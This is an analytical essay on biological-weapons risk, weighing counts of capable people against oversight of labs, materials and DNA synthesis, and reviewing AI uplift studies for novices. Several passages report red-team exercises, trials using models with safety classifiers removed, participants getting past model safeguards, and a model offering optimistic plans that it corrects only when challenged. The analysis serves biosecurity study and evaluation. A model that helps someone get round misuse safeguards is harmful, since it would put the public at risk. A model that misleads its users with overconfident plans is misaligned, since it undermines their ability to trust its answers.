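An extra 100 specialists add as much risk as an extra 10,000 generalists. If better kits or services doubled the generalists' chances of success, the risk would rise by half without adding anyone to either headcount. Better safeguards could halve the risk, also without changing either headcount.

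Teams should be counted separately, because a team's chance of success is not the sum of its members' chances. Five people with complementary skills might each have no chance alone but a 10% chance together, in which case the team should count as 0.1. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right about collective knowledge, the number of teams that could form and stay together in secret matters more than the number of individuals with the right degrees.

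The success probabilities are as hard to measure as the attempt rate, especially the generalists', because it is so small. The effective count in the example would rise from 200 to 1,100 if the generalists' probability were 1% instead of 0.1%, and fall to 110 if it were 0.01%. Even a large trial could not easily distinguish these values. If 100 generalists attempted a harmless task of equal difficulty and all failed, the 95% upper bound on their success probability would be about 3%. The contribution of 100,000 generalists to the effective count could then be anywhere from zero to about 3,000. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 participants, all of whom would have to fail.

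## The objection that oversight and access to materials matter more

Gabon and South Africa each have one working BSL-4 laboratory, so they are equal in a count of such laboratories. King's College London, which scores countries on their laws for managing biological risk, gave South Africa 21 points out of 48 and Gabon four. Some critics of headcounts think differences like this matter more than the number of laboratories or trained people. In their view, the danger depends on who can get hold of dangerous material and work with it unobserved.

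On this argument, a deliberate attacker has to obtain materials, avoid discovery and then do the technical work, and the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries each have 1,000 capable people with the same skills and the same attempt rate. In the first, an attacker has a 10% chance of obtaining materials, a 20% chance of then avoiding discovery and a 10% chance of technical success, so 0.2% of attempts succeed. In the second, the first two chances are 80% and 50%, so 4% of attempts succeed and the risk is 20 times as high, even though the number of capable people is the same.

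### Where the laboratories are and how countries govern them

The newest edition of King's College London's survey, Global BioLabs, dates from February 2023. Fifty-one BSL-4 laboratories were then in operation, about twice as many as a decade earlier, according to Medical Brief (2023). The survey also lists 57 "BSL-3+" laboratories, which are BSL-3 laboratories that take extra precautions for riskier work, such as research on highly pathogenic bird flu. No international guidance defines BSL-3+, so the list includes only laboratories that describe themselves that way. The United States has the most laboratories at the BSL-4 and BSL-3+ levels combined, with 28 in operation.

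The scorecards cover the 27 countries that have or plan a BSL-4 laboratory. Each country can earn up to 20 points for biosafety (preventing accidental exposure and release), 18 for biosecurity (preventing theft and misuse), and 10 for oversight of dual-use research, which has a good purpose but produces results that someone could use to cause harm. Most items earn a point if the country has a relevant law or regulation, and voluntary guidance is not supposed to earn anything.

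Twenty-one of the 27 countries score high on biosafety, but only 12 do on biosecurity. Only Canada scores high on dual-use research. The table shows some of these scores, along with King's College London's separate rating of how well each country is governed in general, based on indexes by the World Bank and others.

| Country | Biosafety (of 20) | Biosecurity (of 18) | Dual-use research (of 10) | Total (of 48) | General governance (0–100) |
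|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 20 | 17 | 9 | 46 | 86 |
| United States | 19 | 18 | 5 | 42 | 60 |
| United Kingdom | 18 | 17 | 5 | 40 | 76 |
| China | 18 | 15 | 0 | 33 | 25 |
| Russia | 15 | 12 | 0 | 27 | 9 |
| Switzerland | 16 | 6 | 2 | 24 | 91 |
| India | 5 | 5 | 1 | 11 | 30 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 29 |

King's College London warns that oversight has not improved alongside the boom in laboratory construction. Its figures partly support this. The 12 of 27 countries that score below 50 for general governance have 24% of operating laboratories (12 of 51) but 56% of those planned or under construction (10 of 18).

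The shift is real but smaller than it looks from those percentages. If laboratories were spread evenly among the 27 countries, these twelve would have 44% of them. Four of the ten new laboratories are in India, so a change in India's plans would alter the percentages. Japan, Singapore and Taiwan, which all score above 70 for governance, are planning new laboratories too. Countries with weak laws also have time to strengthen them before a planned laboratory opens.

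### How the United States vets laboratories and staff

The US Federal Select Agent Program controls both materials and people. An organisation that wants to hold a listed pathogen or toxin must describe its facility, the agents, the planned work and everyone who will have access. Officials review the application and inspect the site before they issue a certificate, which the organisation must normally renew at least every three years. The organisation also needs permission for each transfer of an agent. In 2024, the programme approved 231 transfers and carried out 196 inspections. It approved seven new registrations, one of which had been pending since 2019.

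The FBI checks each person by searching electronic records, and the check is valid for three years. Of the 18 people it identified as barred in 2024, seven were in the country unlawfully and six had been convicted of a crime that carries more than a year in prison. Three were unlawful drug users, one was under indictment, and one had a formal ruling of mental incapacity. The programme granted 4,210 approvals that year, so it refused roughly one application in 235.

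None of these grounds is a sign that someone wants to cause mass death, so we can't tell from the refusals how many attackers the check stops. Attackers may be so rare that the check hardly ever screens one. If one applicant in 100,000 had that aim, about 4,200 applications a year would include one about every 24 years.

Staff who work with Tier 1 agents, the most dangerous category, face closer scrutiny. A rule in the Federal Register (2012) requires their employers to assess them before giving them access and to monitor them afterwards. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* gives examples of the insiders these checks should catch, including a person who takes a research job in order to steal an agent and an employee who helps outsiders under coercion. Employers must also give staff a way to report worrying behaviour, their own or a colleague's. In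 2024, 119 of the 230 registered organisations held Tier 1 agents.

The programme reports that, since it began in 2003, work with select agents in registered laboratories has caused no illness among the general public. Even if that means 22 years without a harmful attack by an insider, the rule used earlier for empty records excludes only attack rates above about 14% a year. It is also impossible to tell how much vetting contributed to this record, because insiders might hardly ever attack even without it.

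### The anthrax letters

Investigators blamed an insider for the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and made 17 others ill. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, sent them alone. His job gave him access to anthrax. He killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so no court tested the evidence.

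Investigators had examined more than 1,000 possible suspects. In 2007 they concluded that the spores came from a single flask that Ivins had created and maintained, which narrowed the suspects to the few people who had ever had access to it. An earlier suspect, Steven Hatfill, had worked at the same institute and had almost unrestricted access to the same strain of anthrax. But he never had access to the rooms that held the flask, and investigators cleared him. A count of the institute's trained staff, or even of everyone there who could use the strain, would have been much larger than the number of people with access to the flask.

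The scientific link to the flask was weaker than the Justice Department had stated, according to the *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), which the National Research Council conducted at the FBI's request. The review found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it. Some of the matching mutations might have arisen independently, and the investigation had not rigorously explored that possibility.

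The committee did not assess the rest of the evidence and took no position on who was guilty. When the review came out, the committee's chair, Lehigh University president Alice Gast, described the science as "consistent with" the FBI's conclusions "but not as definitive as stated" (Associated Press, 2011). The case against Ivins therefore depends more on evidence such as his working hours and behaviour than officials implied. The committee also found no scientific basis for judging what skills the attacker needed, so the case can't be used to determine how many people were capable of the attack.

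Even if the flask was not the source, the bacteria very probably came from a laboratory. The letters contained the Ames strain, which scientists isolated in Texas in 1981 and which has not been found in any other recorded natural outbreak. The Army's institute kept the strain and shared it with laboratories around the world. This supports the critics' view that access to materials matters, though many more people had access to the strain than to the flask.

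The case is less informative about today's vetting, because the select agent programme began two years after the attacks. Even so, a search of criminal and immigration records might well have missed the warning signs. The Justice Department cites emails in which Ivins described growing mental health problems before the attacks. A colleague could have noticed something missing from those records, so the later rules on reporting by staff address a real weakness. But those rules depend on colleagues being willing to report a friend or a superior, and most people with mental health problems are not dangerous.

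If the FBI was right about Ivins, the case also gives some support to headcounts as a measure of risk. Locks and registers cannot keep out the people who have to use the material. If vetting misses a fixed share of dangerous staff, doubling the number of people with access doubles the expected number who get through.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Outsiders have no laboratory stock to take from, so governments have tried to control sales of material. Many researchers buy DNA from companies that make it to order. In gene synthesis screening, the company checks the requested sequence and the customer, and asks further questions if either raises concern. Screening makes people with no other source of material less likely to succeed, but it does much less to stop insiders who already have some.

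Screening protects better when more companies do it, because a customer refused by one company can go to another. *From DNA Synthesis to Vaccines* (Shaw, 2025) describes the first public world map of the industry, which has data on more than 1,000 companies in 81 countries, so no single government can regulate them all.

American gene synthesis screening rules still have a large gap. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* points out that a 2024 federal framework covers only purchases made with federal research money. In May 2025 the White House ordered its science office to revise the framework within 90 days and add ways to enforce it. In July 2026, almost a year after that deadline, the Congressional Research Service could not determine whether the office had done so, according to Legis1 (2026). Legis1 also describes American oversight outside the select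 agent programme as a patchwork of federal guidance and industry self-regulation.

A bill before the Senate, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to require companies to screen both orders and customers, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) gives the maximum penalties as $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for an organisation. Anyone who receives federal funds would also have to stop buying from companies that break the rules.

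Europe had even less law on screening when King's College London compiled its scorecards. Of the 27 countries, only France and the United States earned the point for DNA screening in early 2023, so the United Kingdom and six of the seven EU members on the list went without it. The British government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory across the EU.

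### Laboratories that nobody registered

Registers and licences cover only the people who apply for them. Think Global Health's *Biosecurity's Blind Spot* recounts how officials accidentally discovered an unlicensed laboratory in Reedley, a small city in California. In October 2023, police arrested its operator, Jia Bei Zhu, whose company had sold more than a million COVID-19 tests for nearly $4 million.

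On 6 May 2026 a jury found Zhu guilty on all 12 counts, according to the Mid Valley Times' *Reedley biolab operator found guilty on 12 counts of fraud* (2026). KTNV's *Man with ties to Las Vegas biolab found guilty* lists the counts, none of which was for possessing pathogens, as nine of wire fraud or conspiracy to commit it, two of distributing adulterated and misbranded medical devices, and one of making a false statement to the Food and Drug Administration.

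Before the trial, in early 2026, investigators searched a second site, a Las Vegas house linked to Zhu, and found more than 1,200 samples in its garage. The samples had been at room temperature for so long that most were too degraded to identify. Zhu's lawyer told the Associated Press (2026) that his client, who had been in custody since his arrest, was not involved in any laboratory at the house. Whoever was responsible, the samples stayed there for more than two years after Zhu's arrest, while the authorities were prosecuting him over a similar site. In *Two Illegal Biolabs Reveal Gaps in U.S. Biosecurity*, Howell (2026) uses the two finds to argue for better oversight of biological research.

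*Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* cites a government notice that mentions at least 100 discoveries of listed agents or toxins in unregistered facilities since 2003. Some may have been only old samples in a freezer. The government proposed in the Federal Register (2024) to require reports of such discoveries, which would show more clearly how common they are, although even a complete list would omit undiscovered sites.

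Missing a few sites barely changes a count, but those sites could account for much of the risk. Suppose that each of the 230 registered organisations contributes one unit of risk, and that ten hidden laboratories contribute 20 units each because nobody inspects them. The hidden laboratories would make up 4% of all sites and 47% of the risk. Nobody knows whether real unregistered laboratories are that dangerous. The Reedley convictions suggest fraud for money and are not evidence that anyone there was planning an attack.

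Hidden laboratories are a problem for both sides of this argument. They make headcounts too low, and they make oversight look more complete than it is because regulators cannot assess laboratories they don't know about.

### Is oversight any easier to measure?

Anyone who wants to replace headcounts with a measure of oversight has to show that oversight can be measured. The scorecards are the most detailed attempt, and some of their results are odd. Switzerland scores three points fewer than Russia in total and gets half as many points as Russia on biosecurity, although Switzerland has one of the highest ratings for general governance and Russia has one of the two lowest. The United States earned its point for DNA screening three years before Congress took up the bill that would require such screening.

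The main reason, which King's College London acknowledges, is that the scores rate national laws and do not show whether anyone enforces or obeys them. They also miss rules set by a region or a single laboratory. Across the 27 countries, the scores correlate fairly strongly (0.61) with the quality and stability of government, but there are many exceptions.

GAO's 2026 comparison of American biosafety rules with those of ten other G20 members had the same limit. Nine of the ten had similar key features, according to CIDRAP's *Federal report*, but GAO did not evaluate how fully any of them put its rules into practice. Practice can fall short of the rules even in countries with strict laws, as when Texas A&M University failed to report a brucellosis infection.

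Agencies also publish figures on their own activity, and these figures are easier to collect than evidence of safety. The Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final inspection reports in 2025, 88% of them on time. Prompt reports help laboratories correct problems sooner, but the percentage would be the same even if inspectors had missed a serious problem.

Another option is to keep the count and adjust it for oversight. *Assessing global pandemic risks from emerging infectious diseases* does this in its model of accidental leaks, which adds up the floor area of each country's BSL-3+ and BSL-4 laboratories and multiplies the total by a factor from the King's College London scorecards. This is a sensible way to combine the two kinds of information, but it relies on a lot of guesswork. A third of the BSL-4 laboratories have no recorded floor area, so the modellers gave them the average of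 the others. The scores were also not designed to be multiplied. Canada has more than 11 times as many points as Gabon, but nobody has shown that a Gabonese laboratory is 11 times as likely to have a leak as a Canadian one.

Oversight may still be important, but these problems make its effect about as uncertain as the attempt rate, and they make a country's rank on a scorecard weak evidence about its laboratories.

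Oversight can also weaken while the number of skilled people stays the same. Senator Cotton's bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*, describes screening as a stopgap while the government develops a fuller system. It warns that gene synthesis is becoming more sophisticated and accessible, and that people are getting better at designing new sequences. Remote and automated laboratories may create further gaps, because rules written for a person at a bench may not fit them.

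Suppose that 30,000 capable people each have a one in a million chance of attempting an attack in a given year, and that one attempt in ten would succeed without controls on materials. If those controls block 90% of the successes, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.0003 a year. If new technology reduces the share blocked to 50%, the expected number rises fivefold to 0.0015. Anyone tracking only the headcount would miss this increase, which supports the critics. But the size of the increase also depends on the headcount. With 300,000 capable people, the same loss of control would add ten times as many expected attacks.

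## How much AI assistance helps people with little training

Uplift is how much better a person performs with an AI system than the same person would with other resources, such as a search engine. Kevin Esvelt's count of 30,000 capable people includes only people with doctorates. If AI gives people without that training a real chance of success, the capable group could grow a great deal even if the number of people with doctorates stayed the same. A person who has attempted a task once is no longer new to it, so researchers usually estimate uplift by comparing the results of people who are given AI with those of people who are not.

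In 2024, RAND and OpenAI each ran such a comparison on planning and information tasks, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from the chatbots of the time. In later studies, AI helped novices a lot with written questions, but the evidence that it helps them with laboratory work is much weaker.

### Written tests

The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues released in 2025. It covers practical problems in virology laboratories and leaves out openly hazardous material. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the test to assess the AI model Beam, 172 of the 279 questions require images.

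Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer earns credit only if it picks out every true one. Random guessing would succeed about one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,000 with ten. Expert virologists average only 22%, although they have 15 to 30 minutes per question and can use any resource except AI and colleagues.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model in the original 2025 study beat 94% of the expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialities. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, later tested an OpenAI model before its release, and it scored 52%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) gives a score of 58%.

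A companion test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, covers pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use as weapons. Experts score 31% on it. *Beam Model Technical Report* compares 13 models, which score from 48% to 61%. Because all of them exceed the expert score, that score is no longer a useful warning threshold.

Developers rely heavily on tests like these. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. It concludes that the existing evaluations show that AI-assisted biological attacks are plausible, but show little else. One reason is that no novice takes part. A high score means that a model could give good advice, but a user still has to ask for it, recognise it and act on it.

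### Novices working at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, who work mainly at the AI company Scale AI and at SecureBio, tested novices. Ten participants had backgrounds such as English, philosophy or political science. They answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. Another 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. They did longer coding and design tasks, each working either with AI or without it.

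The AI group could use several models at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The comparison group could use the internet with AI search features turned off. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

AI raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a large effect that made accuracy about 3.4 times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of being right, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, with and without AI.

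On the Virology Capabilities Test the difference was larger still, and novices with AI scored higher than experts without it.

| Who took the Virology Capabilities Test | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Expert virologists without AI | 22% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Novices with AI models of mid-2025 | 28% | Zhang and colleagues |
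| An OpenAI model before its release | 52% | SecureBio |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 58% | Anthropic |

Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On the fourth, a molecular biology test, the novices scored 25%, the experts 33% and the best model alone 49%. The best model alone did better than novices with AI on most of the tests. The novices often lost marks by overruling a correct answer from the model or failing to get one from it, and those who deferred to the AI more tended to do better.

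AI made no clear difference on one long virology design task, where novices scored 58% without it and 53% with it. Both groups had received the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the task therefore tested reading rather than searching for information, which would mean that much of AI's value lies in finding the right source. The evidence for this is weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

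The study has other weaknesses. Most of the written results come from ten people, some participants had tested language models before, and a few found questions from two of the public tests online. None of this is likely to account for a threefold difference. But the novices produced only answers, designs and code, and nobody had to make anything work in a laboratory.

### Novices in a laboratory

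*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of novices doing physical laboratory work with AI. Earlier trials had at most ten participants or covered only short tasks. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields.

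A random draw gave 77 participants access to the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They had five tasks, three of which together served as a proxy for making a virus. They received training only in safety and, for four hours before the draw, in how to use AI. The staff who judged their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

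The study mainly measured how many people completed all three core tasks. The researchers had planned for a large effect, and subject experts and experienced forecasters in a companion study had predicted one.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Experts' and forecasters' prediction | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

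Everyone had overestimated the novices, with AI and without it. The difference between the groups is a single person, and chance easily explains it.

Other results tend to favour the AI group. On one basic laboratory skill, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), but it was larger and significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (80% against 63%). The AI group also mastered this skill about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. So AI seems to have helped more people start the tasks and get further in them, though it did not help more of them finish within eight weeks.

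### What the null result can rule out

A result that is not statistically significant can mean that AI has no effect, or that the trial was too small to detect one. The confidence interval helps to distinguish the two. On the core tasks, the success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI either cutting a novice's chance of finishing by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

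The experts and forecasters had predicted that AI would slightly more than double the success rate, and that ratio is well inside the interval. But only 4 of the 77 novices with AI succeeded, which by standard methods puts their true success rate below about 13%, far short of the predicted 27% or 40%. The trial is good evidence that few novices in mid-2025 could finish this work in eight weeks, with or without a chatbot's help, but it provides little evidence about whether AI doubled their chances.

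Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people in the internet group succeeded, their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. It would have missed even a tripling about a quarter of the time.

The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimates that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 (the upper figure matches the earlier one by coincidence). The estimated probability that AI helps at all is about 85%. The researchers chose this analysis after completion rates turned out low, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. Still, 1.4 is probably the best single estimate for the models of mid-2025.

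The upper limit of 2.6 is an average over tasks of very different difficulty, so it is not a limit for each task. No tool can multiply the success rate by more than 1.8 on a task that 55% of people complete without AI, but on a task that almost nobody completes without AI, the multiple could be far higher than 2.6 and most people would still fail. These harder tasks matter most to an argument based on headcounts, and the trial provides little evidence about them.

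### Why the answers differ

The same generation of models roughly tripled novices' accuracy on computer-based tests but made no detectable difference to whether they finished a laboratory project. Part of the gap arises because experts write the test questions in precise technical language, whereas a novice in the laboratory has to work out what to ask and then judge the reply. In the computer study, when novices with AI said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. An error that would lose one mark on a test can spoil weeks of later work in a laboratory.

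The laboratory trial shows signs of this trouble. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but their requests were correct about as often. Those who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at the basic skill. Between weeks two and eight, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

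Physical skills are also hard to teach in text. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The internet group had eight weeks to watch videos and try again, which made it a much stronger comparison group than people answering questions with a search engine under a time limit.

Part of the disagreement may arise because a doubling of success is harder to detect when few people succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises a novice's chance of drawing up a workable plan from 40% to 80%, and that one in ten people with a workable plan has the practical skill to carry it out. A test of planning would show a rise of 40 percentage points. In the laboratory, success would rise from 4% to 8%, or from about three people to six in groups the size of Active Site's. AI would have doubled success in both settings, but a laboratory trial of that size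 would probably not have detected the difference.

Studies also use "novice" for quite different people, such as an English graduate answering multiple-choice questions and a biology undergraduate working in a laboratory. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) argues that existing evaluations are hard to compare because they differ in how they define non-experts, what they compare them with and how they score the results, and it proposes a common procedure.

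### Developers' own trials and the models of 2026

AI companies run their own trials before releasing a model and publish the results in system cards. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 includes trials of whether the model helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift in these trials as notable, but add that earlier uplift studies were extremely small, with perhaps eight to ten participants. Anthropic says it could no longer confidently rule out that its most advanced model would help people with basic scientific backgrounds, and it added protections as a precaution. That was sensible given the uncertainty, but being unable to rule out uplift doesn't establish how large it is.

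More recent trials have mostly involved people with more training. In a 2026 Anthropic trial for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on written virology work with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone. The ratio of about 1.7 is smaller than the one for novices at a computer, as one would expect when people start with a higher score. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which describes organised groups better than lone beginners.

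The September system card describes an exercise on closing the gap between generalists and specialists. Five biologists with doctorates, two of them specialists in plant disease and three general microbiologists, each worked with an expert in using AI. Each team had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model.

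This suggests that AI can replace much specialist knowledge for someone who already has a doctorate in a nearby field. But there were only five teams, and all of them had AI, so nobody knows how the generalists would have done without it.

Anthropic also asked some of its science fellows to try designing a harmful agent with the model's help. Graders rated the plans only marginally feasible, and the fellows found they needed their own expertise to ask useful questions. The model tended to offer optimistic plans and correct them only when someone objected, so users who knew too little to challenge it carried its mistakes forward. If that holds generally, a better model may help a trained person more than an untrained one, even though the untrained person has more to learn.

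Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the model's system card, which reports that 13 of 16 participants in one biology exercise thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with another recent model, Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no submission so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the best came from a team of experts. The time savings are large, but they are estimates, and they add little to the risk if the resulting plan would fail anyway.

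Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model remains below its higher threshold for biological danger, but doubts that these tests would detect when a model crosses it. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the September decision, asks Anthropic for larger trials with people and for independent risk assessments. Both criticisms are fair. A study of 153 people left the question open, so Anthropic cannot settle it by testing its own product on a dozen or so people.

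Going by the 2026 results, a novice could learn more from the latest AI models than from those of 2025. The latest models score more than twice what experts do on the Virology Capabilities Test and about twice what novices did with the 2025 models, so a novice who simply copied their answers would do far better on paper than Zhang and colleagues' participants did. The 1.4-fold laboratory estimate therefore should not be treated as a limit on what current models can do, and Hong and colleagues warn against reading their results as a worst case. But higher test scores don't show how much the laboratory figure has risen, because the 2025 models already beat most experts on paper and still made little difference in the laboratory.

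Most of the tests above used versions of models with weaker safeguards or none, so they measure what a model could contribute if its safeguards failed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model released in two versions. The public gets Fable, which has strong safeguards against biological misuse, while only organisations that apply and pass a check can use Mythos for biomedical work. In the computer study, which used 2025 models, about 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. That figure may be out of date, because developers have tightened their safeguards since then.

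### Is tacit knowledge still a barrier?

In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments underestimate the risk because they are based on the assumption, shared by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, that making biological weapons takes tacit knowledge. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself complex chemistry and built a bomb, and to past efforts to write down how to produce contagious viruses. They reason that if people can put practical skill into words, a chatbot can pass it on. Harvard's Belfer Center takes a similar view and considers lower barriers for inexperienced people the most immediate danger from misuse of AI in biology.

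The Norwegian case shows that a determined amateur can succeed at difficult technical work alone, but not how often amateurs succeed, because those who give up rarely make the news. The case also involved chemistry, which Aum Shinrikyo found easier than biology.

Active Site's trial is a better test of the argument, and its results partly support both sides. Nine of the 153 novices completed the core tasks without a teacher, and five of those nine had no AI either. More than half of the internet group learned a basic skill that people usually learn from a mentor, which surprised the researchers. Tacit knowledge is therefore not an absolute barrier. But the other 94% of participants failed, even though they worked in a laboratory that someone else had built and stocked, and their tasks were in some ways simpler than the real ones. Someone working in secret would have none of those advantages,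 though they might have years instead of eight weeks.

Brent and McKelvey also believe that the benchmarks understate the danger, while Hong and colleagues suspect that high benchmark scores exaggerate how useful AI is to a novice. Both could be right, because a written test can overstate how much AI helps a beginner who cannot spot its errors and understate how much it helps a trained biologist who can question it for weeks. A laboratory trial with experienced participants would help to settle this. If trained people are the ones closest to succeeding, such a trial would also matter more to the headcount argument than another trial of beginners.

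The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), requested by the Department of Defense, is more cautious. According to a news release about the report, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025), the United States can gain from AI in biotechnology while limiting its misuse. The report finds that AI biological models are still limited in how accurately they can predict whether and how a pathogen causes disease. These models are trained on experimental data, which take years to collect. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was trained on about 200,000 structures that scientists had determined by experiment, according to the National Academies.

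The two documents deal with different tools, so they contradict each other less than their titles suggest. The National Academies assessed specialised software for designing biological molecules and organisms, which mostly helps people who already know some biology. Brent and McKelvey write about general chatbots that could coach someone through work that others have already done. Weak design tools are a reason to worry less about entirely new pathogens, but not much less about known ones, because a person copying an existing virus doesn't need to design anything.

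## Which people and facilities to count when AI lowers the skill needed

Training becomes a worse guide to who is capable when a chatbot can supply some of the skill a person lacks. The person's chance of success also depends on which AI systems they can use and whether the systems' safeguards hold. Anyone counting capable people therefore has to state how much AI help the count assumes and how likely success must be for a person to be included.

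### How AI changes the count

The invented population from earlier, with 1,000 specialists who each have a 10% chance of success and 100,000 generalists who each have a 0.1% chance, has an effective count of 200. If AI raises the generalists' chance to 1% and does nothing for the specialists, the generalists contribute 100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000 and the specialists still contribute 100, so the effective count rises to 1,100. If everyone is equally likely to try, the risk is 5.5 times as high as before, and the generalists account for 91% of it.

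The number of people with more than a 5% chance is 1,000 both before and after, so it doesn't show this change. A lower threshold would show it but exaggerate it.

| Generalists' chance of success | People above 5% | People above 0.5% | Effective count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 0.3% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 400 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 101,000 | 1,100 |
| 4% | 1,000 | 101,000 | 4,100 |
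| 6% | 101,000 | 101,000 | 6,100 |

As the generalists' chance rises from 0.1% to 4%, the risk grows about twentyfold while the 5% count stays the same. From 4% to 6%, the risk grows by only half, but the 5% count becomes 101 times as large. Real people don't fall into two uniform groups, so a real count would grow more smoothly, but its growth would still depend on how many people were near the chosen threshold.

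Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that by mid-2025 AI models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. This is close to the 0.3% row. Tripling the generalists' chance gives an effective count of 400, while multiplying it by 1.4, the laboratory trial's estimate, gives 240. Both totals are only illustrations because neither multiplier is for a complete attack.

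AI could help the specialists too. If their chance rose from 10% to 20% while the generalists gained nothing, the effective count would go from 200 to 300 even though neither headcount would change.

### Whom the AI developers worry about

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy on how capable a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards. Each company describes the people such a model might help, and these descriptions are the closest thing the industry has to a skill threshold.

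Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. The higher one concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, but none of the world's leading specialists, of whom there might be hundreds. A model reaches this threshold if it could take the place of such a specialist.

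OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model High if it gives meaningful help to a "novice", defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, in creating a known threat. A model is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could operate laboratory equipment and do all the work without a human.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes the people of concern as "low to medium resourced actors", a term that refers to their means rather than their education. A virologist working alone and an untrained person with the same savings might both qualify, so deriving a skill threshold from the term would require further assumptions.

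| Developer | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Someone with, for example, a science degree | A well-funded team that lacks a top specialist |
| OpenAI | A "novice" with basic relevant training | An expert, or a model working without people |
| Google DeepMind | An actor with low to medium resources, causing "significant" harm | The same actor, causing "severe" harm |

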